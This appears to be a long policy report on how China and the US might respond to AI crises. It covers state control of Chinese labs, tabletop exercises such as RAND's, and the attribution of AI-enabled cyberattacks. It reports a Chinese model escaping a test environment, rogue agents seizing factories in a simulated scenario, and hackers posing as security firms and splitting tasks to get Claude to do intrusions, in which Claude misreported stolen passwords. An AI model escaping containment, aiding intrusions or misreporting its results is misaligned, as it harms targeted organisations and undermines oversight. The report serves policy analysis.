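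Beijing has quickly tightened its travel controls. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before they travel abroad. Beijing had long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. In September 2026 it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Rules in force since September 15 let officials bar citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

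Officials can also undo foreign deals. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore. The securities regulator then signaled that it would be stricter about share sales by companies with foreign holding structures. StepFun has started dissolving its foreign structure, and Moonshot is discussing a similar move with lawyers, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. Registering in China instead could make it harder for the two companies to raise foreign money.

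On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on core data. It would still let foreigners use restricted models over the internet, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), so the draft would mainly control who can hold a copy of a model.

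Nearly all these powers let officials block what labs do. To get a lab to build something specific, officials rely on contracts, access to state computing and the lab's wish to stay on good terms with them. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and argues that Beijing probably does not need formal nationalization to get most of what it wants.

### Two Bombs, One Satellite

China's closest precedent for a state AGI program is the one that built its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Mao Zedong and other party leaders decided to develop the bomb in January 1955, during a new crisis over islands near Taiwan and after the United States had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War.

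The Soviet Union sent experts, equipment and designs, but in June 1959 it refused to hand over a promised sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its experts. In 1961, during a famine, Chinese leaders argued over whether to suspend the work. They continued, and in late 1962 they created a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai with authority to make ministries, factories and institutes cooperate. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

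The Soviet withdrawal made the program self-reliant and helped persuade leaders to centralize it, but it did not trigger the program, which was already more than four years old. Xi Jinping's call for a "whole nation" effort to build an independent chip supply chain revives the same idea, this time in response to American export controls.

This model fits frontier AI poorly. By the late 1950s the Chinese state already owned the factories and institutes, so it did not have to take them from private owners. The state was also the weapons' only customer. American and Soviet tests had proved that the weapons worked, whereas nobody has shown how to build AGI. Central control also left scientists exposed to politics. In 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, members of a radical faction beat the missile materials expert Yao Tongbin to death.

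### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, regulators stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator investigated it and ordered app stores to remove its app. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

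The campaign tightened state control over the companies without nationalizing them. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and left the New York Stock Exchange. Ma gave up control of Ant. State investors took small stakes in a few subsidiaries, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance stayed privately owned. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Xi held a public meeting with business leaders that included both Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law passed that year promised support for private companies.

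The crackdown is the better guide to how Beijing would handle a lab that displeased it. Officials could have gone further against powerful companies, since they faced little public opposition and no court was likely to stop them, yet they chose fines and board seats. But officials saw those companies as a political problem and did not think the companies held a decisive weapon.

### How AI became a security matter in China

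Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applied securitization theory to official Chinese texts and found that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxieties about technological backwardness and the Communist Party's security made this easier.

This differs from the standard theory, in which leaders need an audience to accept emergency measures. A one-party state hardly needs that acceptance, but it does need effort from people it can't easily supervise, such as a mayor deciding where to spend money or an engineer choosing an employer. In Zeng's account, the security argument serves partly to recruit them.

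Zeng's later book, however, argues that economic goals drive Chinese AI policy more than security does, and that the policy is less unified than outsiders assume. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the American chatbot made Chinese leaders worry both about losing ground to the United States and about the ideas a chatbot might spread at home. The first worry was a reason to speed up AI development and the second a reason to restrict it, and officials acted on both. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, describes considerable admiration for American leadership in the field and a focus on catching up rather than overtaking. Guo and Zhang's comparison of policy texts, in which the Chinese term for safety is closest to "stability", fits the worry about ideas spreading at home.

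Chinese officials were using stronger language by September 2026. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. His list of six AI risks still began with threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

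### After an American breakthrough or a chip cut-off

Mythos is the closest thing to an American breakthrough that Beijing has faced since ChatGPT. Many Chinese commentators first reacted with grudging respect, as ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* shows. But by July officials feared that Washington might use the model against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), and the founder of the security company 360 said that China needed its own Mythos. In August officials were drawing up responses, which could include sanctions, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but they planned no immediate action (The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*).

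Beijing's public response was to protect what its labs already had. The Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and July to discuss limits on foreign access, criminal penalties for leaks and new rules on who may fund start-ups. Nothing suggests that it told them to merge or share research. Mythos may not have prompted this response, since the Manus sale had already alarmed officials and Chinese models had become good enough to be worth protecting.

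A chip cut-off would increase the pressure to consolidate Chinese AI, and a partial one has begun. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth. One person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

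The giants will probably cope best, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, because they have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for Chinese ones. The smaller labs make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. If several of them ran short at once, officials could act without seizing anything, either by offering a struggling lab state computing power with conditions attached or by letting it sell itself to a larger company or a state fund. Within a year or two, China might have three serious developers instead of seven.

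The Cairo Review names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures, and one is losing control of computing because labs depend on foreign clusters or foreign capital. The American rule helps Beijing by reducing that dependence. Chinese officials can ration the computing for any training run that moves home from Malaysia or Japan. Beijing seems willing to accept some scarcity in order to become less dependent, because it has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

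### After an attack or accident involving a Chinese model

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive hacking capabilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship.

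The companies were mostly responding to the draft export controls, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A social media account tied to state television said ministries had been working on the list since the first half of the year, so CrowdStrike's report can't have triggered it. China's safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 had also discussed AI escaping human control well before any of these incidents (ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026)).

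An alleged leak of Chinese secrets drew a faster response. On September 10, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their own users' requests to Claude and training on the answers. Some requests allegedly contained police records and footage from cameras near military sites. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports that the internet regulator summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named, then concentrated on those two. It sent officials to both companies' offices to question executives, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*.

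If the accusation was true, DeepSeek had sent Chinese police data to an American company that works with American intelligence agencies, which would have given Beijing a strong excuse for a takeover. About a month later, however, the same television-linked account announced that DeepSeek had won approval to license its models abroad. Beijing may have found less than Anthropic alleged, or it may have decided that DeepSeek was too useful to punish heavily.

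After a deadly accident, officials would probably summon executives and suspend the app, as they did with Didi, then require testing before release and put a state director on the board. Their response would depend heavily on where the harm occurred. They are not known to have punished DeepSeek over the hacking in 14 foreign countries. A model that spread a rumor during a Chinese bank run, or agents that escaped control in a provincial power grid, would threaten the stability that the party puts first. Either one would lead to both restrictions and more state control. Acceleration would come later, if at all, through funding for defensive AI.

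### In a war over Taiwan

War would give the state the clearest legal path to direct control. Once the state declares a mobilization, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets governments from the county level up requisition civilian equipment, facilities and sites if reserves fall short. They must return the property afterward and compensate owners for direct losses. The law also requires most working-age adults to perform defense service when called. Officials could lawfully take over Alibaba's data centers and assign its engineers to military work without acquiring any of its shares.

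The Chinese government would have a strong motive to take control of AI, because a war would end most legal chip imports and probably most remote access. Smuggling would get harder, although chips already smuggled in would keep working. The armed forces would want computing within days for targeting, intelligence and cyberattacks, and new training runs would wait. As in the United States, the likely result is much more state control and slower progress toward AGI.

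No event in 2025 or 2026 has shown whether a crisis would lead Beijing to take direct control of Chinese AI. China's exercises around Taiwan brought no known change in how the government manages the country's AI labs. A Cairo Review article predicts that even in an acute crisis, Beijing would start with licensing, compulsory access and control of computing, and would expropriate a company only if those measures failed.

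### Whether consolidation would speed China up

One argument for pooling China's AI resources is that its best chips are scarce. RAND criticizes the way China allocates AI chips as inefficient, and a central program could put the best ones in one place. Chipmaking provides some evidence that pooling could work. *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026), an openly partisan essay, cites Reuters reports that engineers from several equipment makers joined a state-owned company in Shanghai in 2023 and had begun building Chinese versions of older chipmaking machines by July 2026. A Shenzhen team built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine in early 2025, but it has yet to make a working chip.

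State control would bring a limited gain in computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese companies held 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.8 to 1 million H100 equivalents, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI held an average of at most 1.3 million each. If Beijing had pooled every AI chip in the country and shut down every other use, it would have had about as much computing as one leading American lab.

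But direct state control would end the competition among Chinese AI companies, which *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls brutal. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, and no state planner chose it in advance. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers, slow down and end up answering mainly to bureaucrats. Exit bans can keep researchers in China, but they can't make them work hard or bring back those who are already abroad.

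Consolidation probably helps most when the target is known. Discipline and concentrated resources are useful for copying machines that ASML already sells or building a bomb that others have tested. Frontier research has required trying many approaches, most of which fail. A Chinese state program might therefore do well at reproducing something like Mythos a year late but badly at reaching AGI first. Some officials might consider that tradeoff worthwhile, since Zeng finds Chinese military thinkers aiming to catch up.

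Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans routinely mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. If Beijing announced that it had merged its labs, Americans could easily make the same mistake, and Washington might respond before anyone knew whether the merged lab worked.

### Whether Washington could provoke it

Beijing has previously tightened control after American moves. In 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold its American business, China added algorithms to its export control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts now cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private companies decide how the state uses frontier AI. When Anthropic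 CEO Dario Amodei called for keeping chips from China but also asked for its cooperation, the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like on those terms (WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

The evidence that a crisis would bring Chinese AI under direct state control is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Several of these measures would probably have come anyway, since Beijing already restricted the travel of strategic scientists, had wanted independence in chips for years, and blocked the Manus sale to stop a private company from buying technology. Beijing also gains from looking more open than Washington. The television-linked account that explained the October draft accused the United States of technology blockades and said that China "is not following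 this path".

An American state AGI program would be a much stronger provocation than anything so far. The Cairo Review suggests that the most important of its five conditions may be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose interests differed from the state's. If Washington secretly pooled its labs, Chinese leaders would have to guess whether those labs had crossed that threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, notes that China may be able to mount a competitive project. Its leaders would have reason to start one even if they doubted they could win, as long as they thought leaving AGI development to DeepSeek and Alibaba was riskier.

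## What officials chose in simulated AI crises

No government has yet had to respond to an AI attack that killed dozens of people, or to a company that claimed to have built AGI, but researchers have asked officials and analysts to play through such crises. In RAND's exercises, players mostly wanted better information, ways to shut down dangerous machines and closer cooperation with AI companies. RAND's main findings include no proposal to take over or merge the labs. In a longer game called Intelligence Rising, governments did take control of companies, but most players were students, researchers and people working on AI.

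### How RAND's exercises work

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises each take two hours and involve 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In the standard version, they play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate its head.

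An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later compare notes from several sessions of the same scenario. They look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans that were missing.

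By late 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios 52 times in all, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. That comes to about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. In one scenario, Cyber Surprise, China gains an advantage in AI-enabled hacking. Three others are triggered, respectively, by a Chinese crash program, a deadly attack and an escaped virus.

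### A Chinese crash program

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to a race, which would have had 60 to 96 seats in total at RAND's usual group size. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

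Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the labs proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed up AI development. Classified data could also increase state control, because a lab that trained on it would need cleared staff and secure buildings, and officials could later threaten to withdraw the data.

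The recommendations resemble the White House's actual plans after DeepSeek released R1, so the players may have been repeating policies that Washington already favored, which is easier than devising new ones, especially in two hours.

Players disagreed mainly about which danger mattered more. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to accept measures that might destabilize relations with China, and their plans would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Such plans are close to what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mean by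 exceptional measures, though the players only recommended them and never had to persuade Congress or the public.

Both turns depended on claims that the players could not check, namely that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company had built it. A company asking for money has a reason to exaggerate, so players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. They also wanted an established framework for working with the labs.

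The government has more influence over a company that asks for help than over one that refuses it. Officials could demand a board seat or a veto over releases in return for support, much as the Federal Reserve demanded a stake in AIG. Predd and colleagues' main findings include no such bargain. When the company asked for help, players seem to have focused mostly on how to help it and how much of its claim to believe.

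### An attack nobody can attribute

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a simulated AI crisis over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

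All four groups argued in the first turn about who was responsible, because the responses they preferred for each culprit were incompatible. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help almost immediately to lock down networks, and it could hardly ask for that help while mobilizing against China.

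Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could, because officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into so many products.

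The possibility of further attacks made players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps. In the second turn every group wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue agents, which Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

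Most of these measures restrict machines that are already in use. Some would also give the state temporary control over private systems, as Australia's intervention power does. But in every group at least some players thought defending against AI attacks would require more AI, and wanted a plan to keep research going during a cyberattack and to deploy defensive AI quickly. Trager made much the same argument after the Hugging Face attack.

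Smith and colleagues do not record any proposal to nationalize or centralize the labs. This is not very surprising, because nobody knew which developer's agents had attacked, so a president would not have known which lab to seize. Players knew that most AI talent works in the private sector. Some wanted a rapid partnership with the labs to analyze the rogue agents, while others suggested that the government build that ability itself.

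The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, combined an accident with a foreign threat in a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April 2025. Players represented American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), they first received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier lab might have lost control of an AI system, then signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

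The institute did not publish the number of players or the measures they chose, so its simulation is little evidence of whether they would have accelerated AI, restricted it or taken control. The simulation does support Smith and colleagues' finding that officials lack a plan. One player, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. This is a fair objection to RAND's emphasis on playbooks, because a plan for a known rogue agent would not help much if officials spent the first week suspecting China.

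### An escaped virus

Viral Uplift, RAND's scenario about biological weapons, has the largest published number of players. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

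Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. They also wanted to monitor the spread of these weapons more closely and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. These measures mostly improve the government's ability to detect a threat, so they do not fit neatly under acceleration, restriction or state control. They are closer to the spending that followed the anthrax letters than to the laboratory controls.

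Players disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" that made existing biological threats worse or a "game changer" that created new ones. They also argued about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The two disputes are probably related. If AI mainly helps people who already know how to make a virus, watching those people may work. But if it lets almost anyone make one, there will be too many people to watch, and limits on the models look more sensible. Players also discussed how much security should slow science and business.

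Shenk and colleagues' main findings do not include a takeover like the one in Convergence Analysis's biotech scenario. Buying one company would do little in their scenario, where several governments are already trying to get similar weapons.

### When the government already backs the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

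In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. Players also have no reliable way to test the model themselves and must depend on the developer's risk assessment.

The European sessions suggest that a government may be reluctant to stop a developer after investing its money and reputation in it. Still, players thought that funding and procurement would help them get more information from developers. A state that controls a lab has more power to restrict it, but may be less willing to do so.

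In the second turn, another company releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. Limiting FlowGPT then no longer stops the attacks, so officials lose their leverage over its developer. Players discussed protecting infrastructure, for example by simulating attacks on critical systems. They spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and afterward wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations.

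| Exercise | Runs and players | What players wanted | Type of measure | What they argued about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs, about 60 to 96 seats | Investment, looser energy rules, data for the labs | Acceleration | Whether to race China or reach an understanding |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 seats | Shutdown powers, isolated data centers, defensive AI | Restriction, with some temporary control and acceleration | Who was responsible, and what civilians should do |
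| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | Early warning and better intelligence | Mostly detection | Whether to restrict models or pursue attackers |
| FlowGPT | 3 runs, 45 to 60 officials | Independent testing, agreed thresholds, information from developers | Mild restriction | Whether to act against a state-backed company |

### The game in which governments took over companies

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2017 onward, has produced the clearest examples of state takeover. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend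 its research effort without knowing what the others will do, and it can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

In most games, governments competed through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Governments competed directly with each other in a large minority of games, which often required them to try to nationalize companies. In China, companies usually worked so closely with the state that players treated the two almost as one team, and the government sometimes nationalized them. American players more often formed partnerships with companies or took large stakes in them. In one game, the United States took a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

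Attempts to nationalize or partner with companies often came near the end of the game, as teams approached the most advanced AI. This fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of a project driven by rising stakes better than the RAND exercises do, and it also fits the Cairo Review's description of Chinese state steering. But the rules encouraged this result. Teams had victory conditions and knew the game would soon end, so an American president on the last turn had no reason to worry about the next election or paying shareholders.

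The rules also made American nationalization harder than Chinese nationalization. The facilitator might require a test, representing opposition in Congress or a company's legal challenge, before an American takeover could succeed. This is a sensible way to include *Youngstown*, but it makes the difference between the two countries partly an assumption of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes use "nationalization" to cover partnerships, so it is hard to tell how often a state took ownership.

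State control did not by itself make the game world safer. Teams that were losing the race launched attacks in quite a few games, and military conflict never improved the ending. Governments sometimes agreed to slow down or develop AI together, but when the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, at least one usually defected. A good ending was most likely when governments recognized the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on thorough verification. Even then, the facilitator normally rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

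Players often fought over Taiwan or blockaded it. This slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it usually did not decide the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add in the study's 2024 preprint that supply shocks made the world less stable and that American elections disrupted long-term strategy. Governments tended to respond to new dangers after the damage was done. In some games, they acted strongly on safety early and then moved on to other goals. The researchers suspect that only a "warning shot", such as an accident, might regain governments' attention. Because the researchers deliberately designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, the slow responses are weaker evidence than their frequency suggests.

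### How far to trust the results

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats in Smith and colleagues' table of participants for Robot Insurgency, fewer than the descriptions might suggest. Eleven of the 17 were in a single session made up entirely of officials. Another session had 12 players, of whom nine were junior analysts and only one was an official. The groups were so different that any agreement Smith and colleagues report among all four is fairly meaningful. But they do not tally individual opinions, so their account does not show whether officials and analysts disagreed within a session.

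RAND also chose the players. It invited officials from offices that dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people its invitees and experts recommended and policymakers who had expressed interest. Officials who spend two hours on an AGI exercise probably take the subject more seriously than colleagues who decline, but skeptics would also take part in a real crisis.

Intelligence Rising has a narrower group of players and even less independent evidence. Five of its 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Most of the rest were for courses, student groups, think tanks, academics and AI companies. Facilitators completed a standard record for only 17 games. The three who reported the results had also designed the game and decided what happened in it, and they acknowledge that these roles may have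 steered the stories.

A scenario's wording can also influence players' answers. In their synopsis of the first turn of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues describe the government struggling to identify the attacker, considering military options and thinking about shutting down digital systems. Players then named attribution and shutdowns among their main concerns. They might have raised both without prompting, but the exercise can't show whether they would have. The culprit also turned out to be a rogue agent in every run. Making China the culprit in half the sessions would show much more clearly how attribution changes decisions in the second turn. Smith and colleagues plan new versions, including one in which players can quickly identify the attacker.

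Players' choices also depend on the options that designers give them. In RAND's games, imaginary staffs bring players a prepared list, which RAND changed slightly between runs. In *Red Kraken*, a CSIS exercise held on July 21, 2026, members of two House committees played Washington during a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 cyber operations played Beijing. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets, including ports, railroads and logistics software. The members could defend a port or leave it exposed, but the rules gave them no way to ration computing power or direct an AI lab, so the game is not evidence that Congress would reject those measures.

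RAND's players had more freedom, and some proposed using electromagnetic pulse weapons or having civilians smash robots. The lack of proposals to take over the labs is therefore somewhat informative. However, RAND's analysts were looking for uncertainties, missing capabilities and missing plans, so they might have left out a passing remark about nationalization.

Domestic politics is mostly absent from RAND's exercises. Facilitators tell players to assume that national politics is much as it is today, but no one plays Congress, a judge or an AI company's lawyers, and the president never responds to the committee's advice. In September 2026, a committee of experienced officials might have recommended something quite different from what President Trump wanted, and their recommendation might have had no effect.

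No one has published a comparison of what players recommended and what the same people later did in office. A player who recommends isolating a data center doesn't have to deal with the hospital that depends on it or explain the decision to voters. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are better suited to that. They show which facts officials would want first and which agencies or companies they would need to call.

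Time may be the most important difference. Wilson waited months before he took over the railroads, but Robot Insurgency covers a single week, so players who ask the labs for help never find out whether that help was enough. Intelligence Rising covers years, and its governments usually try to take control late, after funding and cooperation have had time to fail.

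## Whether blame falls on a foreign rival or on the technology

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled to choose a response until they knew who had attacked, because the responses to different culprits were incompatible. Governments have faced milder versions of that problem since late 2025. Blaming China led to new export controls in one case involving chips, but never to a crash program. Blaming AI companies' own agents led to bills and voluntary promises.

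### How investigators find a culprit

Investigators work back from the damaged computer to the machine that attacked it, then to a person, then to whoever gave that person orders. The evidence usually gets thinner at each step. They start with what the attacker left behind, such as internet addresses, malicious code and the hours when someone was typing. Intelligence agencies can sometimes get much closer to the attackers. In 2014, Dutch spies reportedly watched Russian state hackers through a security camera in the hackers' building. Agencies seldom publish such evidence because doing so would reveal how they got it.

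Investigators of an AI-enabled attack may also be able to use the developer's records. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see an attacker's instructions and account details, which may quickly identify a person but can leave officials unsure of that person's intentions. In November 2026 a South Korean man told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. The police found nothing dangerous, and he had apparently been joking.

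Developers can see only how their own models are used, and not even that when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines. They also have a stake in the findings, because their logs can show how badly their safeguards failed.

A government then has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. Officials may keep quiet to protect a source or a trade negotiation, or because naming a state creates pressure to punish it.

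Blame for an AI-enabled attack can fall on both the person who ordered it and the company whose model carried it out. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, holds the people who direct such attacks responsible, but wants developers' and victims' precautions examined too (Lee, in *AI is knocking on banks' doors*). Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to examine the developer before the attacker is identified. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write down why it posed no threat to national security. It would have to report any event that weakened that argument to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses.

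### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

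Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported stealing passwords that turned out not to work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts, and notified victims and authorities. On November 13 it publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which would fit several governments. It published no evidence that pointed specifically to China, though it may have had better evidence that it couldn't reveal. Security researchers complained that they couldn't check the claim without addresses or code samples.

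Beijing rejected the accusation. In Washington, some of the blame went to the technology. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for AI regulation to become a national priority immediately, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify. No sanctions or new AI law are known to have followed. The next month, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which suggests that blaming a foreign rival does not reliably lead to export controls.

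### The South Korean banks

On September 30, 2026, Shinhan Bank reported a breach, and other South Korean financial firms soon did the same. Authorities estimated that data on more than 67,000 people might have leaked, including incomes and credit limits, according to ABC Color's *China niega conocer ciberataque a bancos surcoreanos y pide cooperación en ciberseguridad* (2026).

The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on October 7. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese-made tool in which an AI agent probes networks for weaknesses, and had left folders on the attack servers open to anyone. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) explains that analysts found records of the attacker's AI sessions in those folders. The best evidence therefore came from files the attacker had carelessly exposed, not from any developer's logs.

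CrowdStrike named no group, but it had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, based on the use of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé, giving an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province. The attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

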